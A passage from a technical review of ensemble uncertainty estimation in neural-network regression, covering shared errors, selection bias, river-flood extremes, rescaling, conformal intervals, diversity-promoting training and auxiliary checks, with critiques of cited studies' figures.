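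The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often two networks are both wrong. If they disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, exactly one of them is wrong. A pair's average error rate is therefore the share of cases that both get wrong plus half the share on which they disagree. Two networks with the same architecture disagreed on about 3% to 4% of the X-ray predictions, but even the best network of each architecture was wrong on 16% to 17%. If both figures count diagnoses in the same way, both networks in a typical pair were wrong on at least 15%. Accepting only the diagnoses on which the pair agreed would then barely lower the error rate.

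Lockfisch and colleagues attribute the errors the networks agreed on to shared systematic biases. They do not identify the source, but one possibility is how they handled uncertain training labels. They set these labels to "present" for three of the five conditions tested and to "absent" for the other two, and any mistake in that rule would affect all 50 networks. The networks also had little opportunity to differ, since they shared their pretrained weights and everything else about their training.

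### Cases missing from the data

Selective sampling does less harm when it depends only on the inputs. If a fleet rarely flies in hot climates and air temperature is an input, the few hot-climate records still contain the right gas temperature for that input. The ensemble has less data for hot climates, and the spread of its predictions may widen.

The problem is worse when a case's chance of entering the data depends on its outcome. Suppose that a crew shuts down any engine that exceeds a limit $L$ and that the recorder saves only completed runs. If the true temperatures at some operating point follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the saved readings is

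$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid y<L] = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}, \qquad a=\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. With a limit of 620 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C, the saved readings look like this.

| True average at the operating point | Average of saved readings | Shared error | Standard deviation of saved readings |
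|---|---|---|---|
| 608 °C | 607.7 °C | 0.3 °C | 5.6 °C |
| 620 °C | 615.2 °C | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 626 °C | 616.8 °C | 9.2 °C | 2.7 °C |

The shared error is largest at the hottest operating point, where the saved readings also vary least. A variance output trained on those readings would therefore be lowest where the predictions are least accurate.

Under-represented groups cause a similar error if the inputs do not identify them. Suppose 5% of the engines in the training data are of a type that runs 20 °C hotter, and engine type is not an input. The members predict 1 °C too high for the common type and 19 °C too low for the rare one, and they agree in both cases. Adding engine type as an input would turn this into a problem of scarce data, which the spread might show.

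#### Alzheimer's patients followed for longer

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) reports a likely selection bias in its own data. The model forecasts five years of symptoms and brain volume for participants in ADNI, a North American research cohort. For people with mild cognitive impairment, the median predicted time to dementia was 2.0 years, compared with 3 to 5 years in earlier research on the same cohort.

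Hariharan and colleagues suspect that the predicted time to dementia is too short because of how they cut patient histories into training examples. A participant with five visits provides four examples, so people who stay in the study longest contribute most, and many of their later visits fall shortly before or after the onset of dementia. Training also deliberately oversampled visits at which the diagnosis changed, which could have the same effect. The forecasts stop after five years, so the median would also be too short if it left out people whose predicted onset came later.

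None of these causes would make the ensemble's five members disagree, because all five were trained on bootstrap samples from the same pool of visits. The model's 90% intervals for a dementia severity score contained 94.1% of the true values, so a standard coverage check on that score did not reveal that the predicted onset was too early.

The spread did vary between groups of patients. For the severity score, in standardised units, it was as follows.

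| Diagnosis at the time of prediction | Test cases | Spread | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 333 | 0.123 | 0.583 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 420 | 0.600 | 0.901 |
| Dementia | 121 | 0.959 | 1.285 |

Hariharan and colleagues also grouped patients by predicted course, and found a spread of 0.092 for stable patients and 0.415 for those declining rapidly, who are rarer in the data. They conclude that the model correctly signals its limited knowledge of under-represented patients. Scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mild cognitive impairment is the largest group in the table and its spread is almost five times that of people with normal cognition. (The two breakdowns are also hard to reconcile. No group by predicted course has a spread above 0.415, but the average over the three diagnoses is about 0.47.)

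The study does not report the severity score's error for each group, so it is unclear whether a spread of 0.959 is large enough for patients with dementia. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors are larger in sicker patients. It used ADNI and a second cohort, OASIS-3, with intervals set by conformal prediction instead of ensemble spread. The 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage overall, but in ADNI, one of the two models covered 90.6% of visits by men, 85.4% of visits by people aged 80 or over, and 82.5% of visits by people with the most severe symptoms.

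The last figure comes from only 40 visits, too few to rule out a true coverage of 90%. The average over many subgroups is more reliable. For groups defined by genetic risk or disease severity, coverage was on average 6.1 percentage points too low (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For groups defined by sex, age, education or race, the average shortfall was zero, although coverage was too low for some of these groups, such as the oldest patients.

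The study's headline figure is harder to accept. It reports that population-wide intervals fall short for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and coverage level, which leaves 11 exceptions. But for one model on ADNI, the published table has 18 such combinations, and the population-wide intervals are more than one point short in only six of them. That makes 12 exceptions for this model alone. The count of 57 probably includes failures of a second method, which fits separate intervals to each subgroup.

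*Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) reports a similar problem with depression scores. All the methods it compares reach 90% coverage overall, but coverage differs markedly between demographic groups.

A narrow spread in an under-represented group is also easy to misread. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) finds that model uncertainty is higher for elderly faces, which are scarce in its training data, but that an ensemble gives narrower intervals than one of the Bayesian methods. The paper suggests that the ensemble is more robust where data are scarce. However, ensemble members that share an error would produce equally narrow intervals, and the comparison is based on four sample photographs.

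### Predictions pulled towards the middle

With few extreme examples to learn from, networks often predict values that are too moderate. For example, according to *ReBA-Pred-Net* (2026), models that estimate age from brain scans typically overestimate the age of younger people and underestimate that of older ones. *ERMoE* (2025) found that, among 797 people from ADNI, predicted age rose by only 0.887 years for each additional year of true age. The predicted age of someone 20 years older than the age at which the errors average zero would therefore be about 2.3 years too low.

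Part of this effect is unavoidable. Even the best possible prediction, the true average for each input, varies less than the target because it leaves out the noise. Its errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the slope of predicted against true values is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y},y)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{y})}{\text{Var}(y)} = R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. The figures in *ERMoE* imply that its predictions explain roughly 85% of the variance in age, for which a slope of 0.85 would be normal. A slope of 0.887 is therefore no evidence that the network learned too little about old people.

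Before blaming the training data, a builder should therefore group the errors by the predicted value as well, as section 3 recommended.

### River flows beyond the record

Gallant and Wilson's October 2026 preprint on river flow is the most informative test of ensemble spread at rare extremes because they grouped their errors both ways. They studied 269 Canadian catchments whose rivers have no dams or other regulation. Their ten networks differ only in their random seeds. Each takes as input a year of daily weather and fixed properties of the catchment, such as its area, slope and glacier cover. They trained the networks on about 2.3 million daily flows from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on 877,729 from 2013 to 2022. In the median catchment, the mean squared error is a quarter of the variance in flow, which is comparable to established models.

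#### Near-perfect ranking, with or without the spread

The spread ranked the errors almost perfectly, with an AUSE of 0.071, which Gallant and Wilson computed from root-mean-square errors. Their published curves can be converted into the share of the total squared error on the first 10% of days a user would check.

| Which 10% of days to check | Share of squared error, all days | Share of squared error, highest tenth of observed flows |
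|---|---|---|
| Largest actual errors (oracle) | 98% | 96% |
| Highest spread | 92% | 67% |
| Highest predicted flow | 89% | 60% |
| Random choice | 10% | 10% |

Checking the 10% of days with the highest ensemble spread would catch 92% of the squared error. Checking the 10% with the highest predicted flow, which doesn't require measuring disagreement, would catch 89%. Ranking is easy in these data because nearly all the squared error falls on a small share of days, mostly when rivers are high. Most of the spread's success therefore comes from being larger when the predicted flow is larger. During high flows, the spread has a bigger advantage over predicted flow, but both rank the errors less well.

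#### Error grows faster than the spread

The size of the spread is much less accurate. The table gives the error-to-spread ratio and the mean error for four of the ten groups. Flows are in millimetres of water per day over the catchment, and a positive error means the river was higher than predicted.

| Tenth of days | Ratio, grouped by predicted flow | Mean error | Ratio, grouped by observed flow | Mean error |
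|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest flows | 2.10 | −0.01 | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | −0.03 | 2.23 | −0.16 |
| Ninth | 4.37 | +0.07 | 2.27 | −0.08 |
| Highest flows | 4.27 | +0.25 | 5.76 | +1.30 |

When the predictions are divided into ten groups by predicted flow, the ratio of error to spread rises from about 2 to about 4 with increasing flow, but does not rise further in the highest group. Across the lower nine groups, the error grows roughly as the spread to the power of 1.30 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.41), so when the spread doubles, the error grows by a factor of about 2.5. No constant factor can therefore correct the spread at both low and high flows.

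The problem occurs in every catchment in the region, with ratios above 1 that range from 1.03 to almost 11. A spread that ranks errors well is not necessarily the right size. In the 10% of catchments where the spread ranks errors best, the median ratio is 3.45, the highest of any group.

To examine the rarest floods, Gallant and Wilson compared the observed flows with each catchment's own record from 1980 to 2005.

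| Observed flow above | Daily flows in the test | Error-to-spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of the record | 100,974 | 5.65 |
| 99th percentile | 13,295 | 10.40 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,023 | 14.41 |
| Historical maximum | 603 | 17.93 |

By definition, each of the 603 flows in the last row is higher than any training example from the same catchment, although the training data may include higher flows from wetter catchments. Flows above the 99.9th percentile were also 2.3 times as common in the test period as expected from the earlier record.

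#### How far to trust the ratio of 17.9

The figure of 17.9 is inflated because grouping days by observed flow collects underestimates (see section 3), and some of those days may have only the spread of an ordinary day. In the highest tenth of flows, grouping by observed flow gives a ratio of 5.76, about a third higher than the 4.27 from grouping by predicted flow. Gallant and Wilson don't give this comparison for flows above the historical maximum, where the inflation could be greater. However, the ratio leaves out each group's mean error, which makes it too low as a measure of total error.

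Noise, including gauge error, also raises the ratio. A gauging station measures the water level and converts it to flow with a rating curve, which hydrologists fit to occasional direct measurements of flow. Extreme floods usually exceed the highest of these measurements. Gallant and Wilson cite typical errors of 10% to 20% for high flows, with more uncertainty when the curve is extrapolated, and argue that these errors alone cannot explain such a steep rise.

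The test can also miss errors in rating curves. If a station's curve gives flood flows that are 15% too low, and the station used the same curve before and after 2005, the training and test data contain the same error. The networks learn this error, as they learned the low sensor readings, and it does not show up in the ratio.

The 603 flows probably come from far fewer than 603 separate floods, since high water lasts for days and one storm can affect neighbouring catchments. The preprint gives no confidence interval for the 17.9, and it is a single recent study of one region and one type of network. The rise from about 2 to about 4 is the more dependable result, because it uses groups that a forecaster could identify in advance.

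Even so, neither result gives the failure rate among accepted predictions. A high predicted flow usually comes with a high spread, so a threshold on spread would flag many of those days for checking. The greatest danger is a flood on a day when both the predicted flow and the spread are low. Gallant and Wilson do not report how many of the 603 record flows had a low spread.

### Shared errors that cancel in a comparison

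Some shared errors do less harm when the user needs the difference between two predictions. The evidence comes from another task, in which language models answer surveys in place of people. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six models from four families to answer 60 opinion questions as if they were residents of 12 countries, then compared the answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the error variance, even though they differ from one another much more than networks trained with different seeds do. Of that shared variance, 65% was the same in every country.

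Subtracting one country's estimate from another's cancels the constant part of the bias, so disagreement between the models was better at identifying wrong estimates of the difference between two countries than wrong estimates for a single country. Given one wrong and one acceptable estimate, the models disagreed more on the wrong one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single countries.

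Zerhoudi also used data from seven countries to estimate the constant error for each question, then subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement did not change, because the correction shifted every model's answer by the same amount.

The faulty temperature sensor has a similar effect. If an engine warms from 640 to 650 °C, the sensor records 608 and 617.5 °C. A forecast based on these readings would show a rise of 9.5 °C, which is nearly correct even though both readings are more than 30 °C too low. But if the engine warms from 590 to 640 °C, the temperature passes the level at which the sensor's fault begins, and the forecast shows a rise of 18 °C instead of 50 °C.

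## Ways to correct or supplement the signal

A builder with held-out cases can correct the size of the spread fairly easily. Changing which predictions have a low spread is harder and requires different training, or a second signal that does not depend on disagreement.

### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction multiplies every spread by one constant, $a$, fitted to the errors on held-out cases. If the errors are normal, the most likely value of the constant is given by

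$$a^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{s_i^2\,(M+1)/M}.$$

For the ten invented temperature predictions in section 3, $a$ is 1.18. The error-to-spread ratio, another reasonable choice of constant, is only 1.01. The formula above divides each error by its own spread, so it gives more weight to cases such as case 3, which has an error of 11 °C and a spread of 4 °C.

Neither constant changes the order of the cases (section 3), so a threshold can reach only the failure rates that it could reach before rescaling. Rescaling does let users read the spread in degrees.

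A constant multiplier also gets the size of the error wrong if the error grows faster than the spread. If the typical error is $k s^p$, the right multiplier is $k s^{p-1}$, which is constant only if $p = 1$. In the river data of Gallant and Wilson, $p$ was about 1.3. If spreads range over a factor of ten, the right multiplier doubles from the lowest spread to the highest. A constant that is correct in the middle then overstates the error by about 40% at the lowest spreads and understates it by about 30% at the highest, where the floods are. Using a power of the spread would fix the size but leave the ranking unchanged, as would any increasing function of the spread.

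Multiplication cannot help a prediction with a spread of zero either. Adding a constant noise variance, $b^2$, can:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}^2 = a^2 s^2 + b^2.$$

In the ten invented cases, the five with the lowest spreads have a mean squared error of 36.6 and a mean squared spread of 18, compared with 92.4 and 87.6 for the other five. The straight line through these two points has $a^2 = 0.80$ and $b^2 = 22.2$. The correction changes the spread from 2 to 5.0 °C for case 1 and from 12 to 11.7 °C for case 10. Ten cases are far too few for a real fit, but the example shows how a noise term raises low spreads that understate the error.

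#### Scaling by the predicted value

To change the ranking, the multiplier has to depend on something other than the spread, such as the predicted value. The builder groups held-out cases by predicted value, computes the error-to-spread ratio in each group, and multiplies each new spread by the ratio for its group. Suppose the ratio is 1.5 below 600 °C and 3 above. A prediction of 580 °C with a spread of 4 °C then gets a corrected spread of 6 °C, while one of 640 °C with a spread of 3 °C gets 9 °C, so the second prediction now ranks as more uncertain than the first.

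Using a separate multiplier for each range of predicted values suits quantities such as river flow, where the spread understates the error more as the predicted value rises. Each group needs enough cases, because 20 cases only narrow the multiplier to between 0.77 and 1.44 times its estimate (section 5). All predictions in a group get the same multiplier, so a large error that the ensemble members share on a few of them still goes unnoticed. If the ensemble predicts an ordinary day when a flood is coming, the spread also gets the multiplier for ordinary days.

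### Five interval methods on real engines

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much a missing noise term can matter. It used Rolls-Royce data from 128 engines, with 122 for training and tuning and the other six for testing. The networks predict gas temperature from three shaft speeds and two pressures. Five methods produced intervals with a target coverage of 95%.

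| Method | What should set the interval width | Coverage | Mean width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks with different seeds | Spread plus a noise estimate | 35% | 6.8 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Dropout, 50 masks | Spread plus a noise estimate | 96% | 70.6 °C | 9.1 °C |
| One network, constant width | Typical held-out error | 94% | 32.2 °C | 6.7 °C |
| Network that outputs both bounds | Penalties for wide intervals and for misses | 98% | 39.7 °C | 7.6 °C |
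| Networks that predict a variance | Predicted noise plus spread | 96% | 37.1 °C | 6.5 °C |

The paper calls the ten-network ensemble a bootstrap, although all ten networks train on the same data. The ensemble had the lowest average error and by far the worst coverage, at 35%. The paper describes adding a noise estimate from held-out errors, but the intervals are too narrow to include one of a realistic size. They were 6.8 °C wide, which implies a standard deviation of 1.7 °C, while the ensemble's root-mean-square error was about 7.4 °C. Noise of that size alone would have made the intervals about 29 °C wide. The reported coverage therefore seems to reflect only the spread of the networks' predictions, which was too small by a factor of about four.

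The constant-width method ignores disagreement and cannot rank predictions, but it still reached 94%. The benchmark results do not show how well any method ranks errors, so it is unclear whether multiplying the ensemble's spread by four would be more useful than using a constant width.

Coverage also depended on the phase of flight. The ensemble's intervals contained 26% of true values in takeoff, 35% in climb and 56% in cruise. The dropout intervals contained 96% of true values overall and nearly all of them in climb and cruise, but only 53% in takeoff.

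These overall figures may be unreliable. The ensemble's overall results are nearly identical to its climb results, which looks like a copying error. The constant-width method covered at least 99% in every phase but 94% overall, which is impossible if the overall figure pools the phases. The ensemble's coverage was far too low in each phase, so that finding does not depend on the overall figures. Barry-Straume and colleagues also note that six test engines may not represent the full range of service conditions.

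### Conformal prediction with the spread as divisor

The usual 95% interval multiplies a standard deviation by 1.96, which assumes normal errors. Conformal prediction takes the multiplier from the calibration errors themselves, so it needs no such assumption. The builder sets aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training, and computes a score for each:

$$u_i = \frac{|y_i-\bar{y}_i|}{s_i}.$$

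For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the multiplier $q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new case is $\bar{y} \pm q\,s$.

The ten invented predictions, used as calibration data, have scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.63, 0.89, 1.00, 1.25, 1.33, 1.71 and 2.75. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so $q$ is the ninth score, 1.71. A new prediction with a spread of 3 °C gets an interval of ±5.1 °C, and one with a spread of 9 °C gets ±15.4 °C. The plain version, which leaves out the division, gives ±12 °C in both cases.

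For 90% coverage, $q$ rises to 2.75. For 95%, $k$ would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method gives no finite interval. A 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99.9% interval requires at least 999.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. In the example, it is among the nine lowest of 11 with a probability of 9/11, or 82%. In general,

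$$P\left(|y-\bar{y}| \le q\,s\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets and over all future cases. Any one calibration set may give somewhat higher or lower coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the actual coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

The average does not show how often the intervals contain the true value for low-spread predictions. For example, 90% intervals could contain only half the true values for the 20% of predictions with the lowest spreads, and all the true values for the rest. Dividing by the spread can make this more likely, because it gives the narrowest intervals to the predictions that users are most inclined to trust.

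A builder can come closer to answering the question by calibrating only on accepted predictions, provided the threshold is fixed in advance. With a threshold of 6 °C, the five accepted cases in the example have absolute errors of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11 °C. For 80% coverage, $k$ is 5, so the plain conformal interval is ±11 °C, slightly wider than the tolerance of ±10 °C. If the interval had been within the tolerance, at least 80% of future accepted predictions would be correct on average, but some kinds of accepted prediction could still fail much more often than others.

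Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for engine data. Barry-Straume and colleagues describe the plain method without testing it, and warn that readings grouped by engine or correlated over time can invalidate the guarantee. Unfamiliar inputs also break the guarantee, as the image tests in section 6 showed.

### Members that differ more

Rescaling and conformal prediction start from an ensemble's existing spread. Three training methods are designed to make that spread more informative.

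#### Bootstrapped deep ensembles

Ordinary bootstrap resampling makes each ensemble member less accurate. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) estimate the effect of a different data sample without that loss. They train a standard deep ensemble whose members predict a mean and a variance, and save each member's state 70% of the way through training. They then draw a new target for every training input from the normal distribution that the member predicts, and repeat the last 30% of training from the saved state on these simulated targets.

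The late restart matters. Training a member again from scratch would also change its random starting point, whereas a member that resumes from a nearly finished state should settle close to its original solution. The change in its prediction then reflects the new targets alone. With $\tilde{\mu}_m$ for the retrained member's prediction, the variance of the ensemble mean is estimated as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\tilde{\mu}_m-\mu_m\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}.$$

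Suppose retraining shifts the five temperature predictions by −4, 3, 5, −3 and 4 °C. The first term is 15 and the second is 2.5, which gives a standard error of 4.2 °C, compared with 1.6 °C from the spread alone.

Sluijterman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which the true function was known. They fitted random forests to eight benchmark data sets, treated the forests as the truth and generated 100 new data sets from each. At every input, an 80% interval should contain the true function's value in about 80 of the 100 repetitions. On the concrete-strength data, the typical gap between actual and intended coverage was 16 percentage points for the new method, 29 for the ordinary deep ensemble and 57 for the ordinary bootstrap. The new method beat the ordinary ensemble on seven of the eight data sets.

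On four of them, the random seeds accounted for only 52% to 63% of the estimated variance, so an ordinary ensemble spread would be roughly 20% to 30% too small. The data sample contributed more here than in the taxi experiment in section 2, where seeds accounted for about three quarters of the variance.

Training takes 30% more computation, and prediction takes twice as many network evaluations. Accuracy is unchanged because the original members still make the prediction. Shared bias remains because the simulated targets come from the members' own predictions and repeat their errors. At some inputs in the housing data, the bias was large and the intervals failed. The paper also discourages using these intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs.

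#### Rewarding disagreement away from the data

*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces MOD, a method that trains ensemble members to disagree. At each training step, MOD draws random inputs from the whole allowed range, which need no true values. It subtracts $\gamma$ times the variance between members at these inputs from the loss on the real training examples, so training rewards disagreement wherever the examples do not prevent it. The paper recommends the largest $\gamma$ that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data. In a one-dimensional test, a $\gamma$ of 3 widened the intervals mainly in gaps in the training data, while a $\gamma$ of 10 made them wide everywhere.

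Researchers tested ensembles of four networks on nine standard data sets, leaving the cases with the top 5% of target values out of training. On those cases, the negative log-likelihood improved for six data sets and worsened for three. In another test, networks trained on 2,000 photographs of men estimated the ages of the oldest people, who were also left out of training. The score improved from 1.31 to 1.13 for this group and improved slightly for ages included in training.

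The method needs more memory, and the members have to train together because the reward depends on all their predictions. Jain and colleagues expect only a small increase in training time. A harder problem is that random inputs may look nothing like the unfamiliar cases that occur in practice, just as random pixels look nothing like a photograph from a new hospital. The amount of disagreement far from the data also depends on $\gamma$, which the builder chose without knowing the errors there.

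#### Anti-regularised ensembles

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, reverse the usual practice of keeping weights small. Their method, DARE, rewards large weights as long as the training loss is below a set limit. Whenever the loss rises above the limit, the reward switches off until the fit has recovered.

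Large weights do the least damage to the fit where they multiply inputs, or hidden nodes, that are nearly always close to zero in the training data. The weights therefore grow most in those places. If an unfamiliar case activates one of these nodes, the large weights amplify it differently in each member and the predictions scatter. For a linear model, the variance of the predictions is

$$\sum_k x_k^2\,\max\left(\frac{C}{v_k}-w_k^2,\ 0\right),$$

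where $v_k$ is the mean square of input $k$ in the training data, $w_k$ is its best weight, and $C$ depends on the loss limit. Take two inputs with typical sizes of 1 and 0.1, and ignore $w_k$. A new case in which both equal 1 has about seven times the spread of a typical case, almost entirely because of the second input.

de Mathelin and colleagues tested five-member ensembles that count vehicles in traffic camera images. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on unfamiliar images, and includes their test of MOD.

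| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary deep ensemble | MOD | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cameras | 6.04 | 6.24 | 3.64 |
| A bus blocks much of the view | 3.66 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Water drops on the lens | 2.25 | 2.32 | 2.33 |

DARE helped considerably with new cameras and with buses, but not with water drops. MOD did no better than an ordinary ensemble, which weakens the original case for it. DARE scored somewhat worse on familiar images, 1.18 instead of 1.03 in the camera test. "Reliable" in the DARE paper's title is too strong, because the calibration error for new cameras fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. The paper also limits the method to fully connected networks with activations such as ReLU.

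None of the three training methods gives the ensemble members new information about the true function. The methods can make the members agree less often where data are missing, but they do not correct errors that the data cause.

### Bayesian networks instead of an ensemble

A builder could also replace the ensemble with a Bayesian neural network, which has a firmer theoretical basis. Calculating the exact distribution of the weights is impractical, so most builders use variational inference, which approximates each weight's distribution with a simple one. The builder then draws several sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and uses the standard deviation of the predictions in place of the ensemble's spread.

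Farris and colleagues compared two such networks, LRT and RAD, with a five-member ensemble. LRT treats the weights as independent, and RAD links them through a common random factor. Both used 20 draws per prediction. The data were 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules, with a random tenth held out for testing, so the test cases resemble the training data. All the networks had two hidden layers of 15 nodes. The table gives averages over five training runs, with errors and uncertainties in meV per atom.

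| Training data | Method | Mean absolute error | Mean stated uncertainty | Calibration error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Ensemble | 6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| | LRT | 21 | 41 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| | RAD | 21 | 21 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20% | Ensemble | 35 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| | LRT | 54 | 115 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| | RAD | 77 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
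| Organic molecules | Ensemble | 7.1 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| | LRT | 7.7 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | RAD | 7.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The ensemble had the lowest mean error every time and ranked the errors best in two of the three settings. Its total training time on the full titanium dioxide data was 1.3 hours, slightly more than for the Bayesian networks, but it made its predictions about 20 times faster. (The paper's conclusion also credits the ensemble with the lowest calibration error, but its own table gives that to RAD on titanium dioxide.)

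RAD shows why average calibration is not enough. With 20% of the data, it had an excellent calibration error of 0.05 but a very poor negative log-likelihood of 58, compared with −3.3 for the ensemble. A few very large errors with very small stated uncertainties caused the poor score. Such errors barely change average coverage, but they matter most for safety.

The ensemble's ranking was better but far from safe. Farris and colleagues took the quarter of predictions with the highest uncertainty and measured what share were also in the quarter with the largest errors. A random ranking would give 25% on average, and the ensemble gave 42% on the full titanium dioxide data, 55% on the reduced data and 53% on the molecules. Someone who accepted the other three quarters of the predictions would still accept 58%, 45% and 47% of the large errors. Whether those errors exceed a tolerance depends on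 the application, and Farris and colleagues do not set one.

### A second signal

If the members agree on a wrong answer, a check that does not use their agreement may still raise an alarm.

#### Distance from the training data

A distance score measures how unusual an input is. Builders usually compute it from the features in one of the network's last hidden layers. With $\phi(x)$ for the features of an input, and $m$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the features in the training data, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

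$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-m)}.$$

The covariance lets the score detect unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose there are two features, shaft speed and pressure, in standardised units, with a correlation of 0.95. A case with both at 1.5 has a distance of 1.5. A case with the speed at 1.5 and the pressure at −1.5 has a distance of 9.5, although each value is unremarkable by itself. Five networks that extrapolate along the same smooth surface could agree perfectly on that second case.

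In the image tests by Gustafsson and colleagues, a feature-based rule nearly restored coverage when cell counts or chair angles fell outside the training range, but it helped little on real images. Feature distance also cannot detect errors that the ensemble members share on familiar inputs, or changes that the features do not capture.

#### A trained error predictor

An error predictor is a separate model trained on held-out cases to predict the size of the ensemble's errors. Its inputs can include the original inputs, the ensemble's prediction and the spread. If all the members fit too smooth a curve in one operating range, the held-out errors there will be large even though the spread is small, and the error predictor can learn to predict large errors in that range.

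Barry-Straume and colleagues describe an earlier example by Khosravi and others, in which an ensemble supplies the mean and its spread, and a separate network estimates the variance of the remaining errors. Tuning this second network for the coverage and width of the prediction intervals reportedly improved their quality by 28%. If a predictor can learn the sign of the error as well as its size, subtracting the predicted error from the ensemble mean is better than only issuing a warning.

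The method needs many labelled cases beyond those used for training, which is a serious obstacle with small data sets. It also has no errors from unfamiliar inputs to learn from, and may extrapolate to them as poorly as the ensemble does.

#### Physical limits

Physical knowledge can expose some wrong predictions without any data. For example, river flow cannot be negative, and the energy of a diamond crystal must rise as it is stretched moderately from its natural spacing. In the carbon study in section 6, the predicted energy levelled off while the spread stayed low, so checking the curve's shape would have revealed the failure that disagreement missed. Applying a physical limit after prediction also leaves the members free to differ, whereas every member of the hybrid ensembles in section 5 contained the same formula. However, physical checks miss most wrong predictions because most are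 physically possible.

The three signals respond to different failures.

| Failure with a low spread | Distance | Error predictor | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members extrapolate alike, far from the data | Usually detects it | Unreliable | Detect impossible results only |
| Members share too smooth a curve within the data | No | Yes, with enough held-out cases there | Rarely |
| Training and held-out labels have the same bias | No | No | Detect impossible results only |

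A builder can require the spread and all three other signals to be acceptable before accepting a prediction, but every added check rejects some good predictions. If each of these three signals independently flags 5% of good cases by mistake, together they send about 14% of good cases for needless checking. The builder has to measure the failure rate again for the combined rule.

### Reference data for biased labels

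Suppose, as in section 7, that the temperature sensors read 5% low above 600 °C, so that a true 640 °C is recorded as 608 °C. Rescaling won't correct this error, because the predictions match the recorded values. Conformal intervals will contain the stated share of future readings, but those readings will have the same error. Checks for unfamiliar inputs or impossible temperatures will also miss it, because the inputs are familiar and 608 °C is possible.

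The only way to correct a bias in the training targets is to measure the true value independently for some of the same cases, for example with a separately calibrated probe. A second sensor calibrated against the original one would have the same bias. The paired measurements show how large the bias is, and the builder can then correct the targets and retrain the ensemble. Retraining moves the predictions closer to the true values, though their spread may hardly change.

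With this fault, a recorded 580 °C could mean a true temperature of 580 °C, where the sensor is accurate, or 611 °C, where it reads 5% low. Every reading between 570 and 600 °C has two possible true temperatures, so no formula based on the reading alone can correct it. The builder would have to use the shaft speeds and pressures to work out which is right, or replace those labels with reference measurements.

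Other biases require different reference data. For rivers, direct measurements of flow during floods can replace values extrapolated from a rating curve. If the recorder saves only completed engine runs, the builder needs a sample of runs saved regardless of outcome.

Some of the scarce reference measurements should go to a random sample of accepted predictions, rather than all of them going to the predictions with the highest spread. Users check high-spread predictions anyway, and a bias that all ensemble members share can be just as large where they agree.
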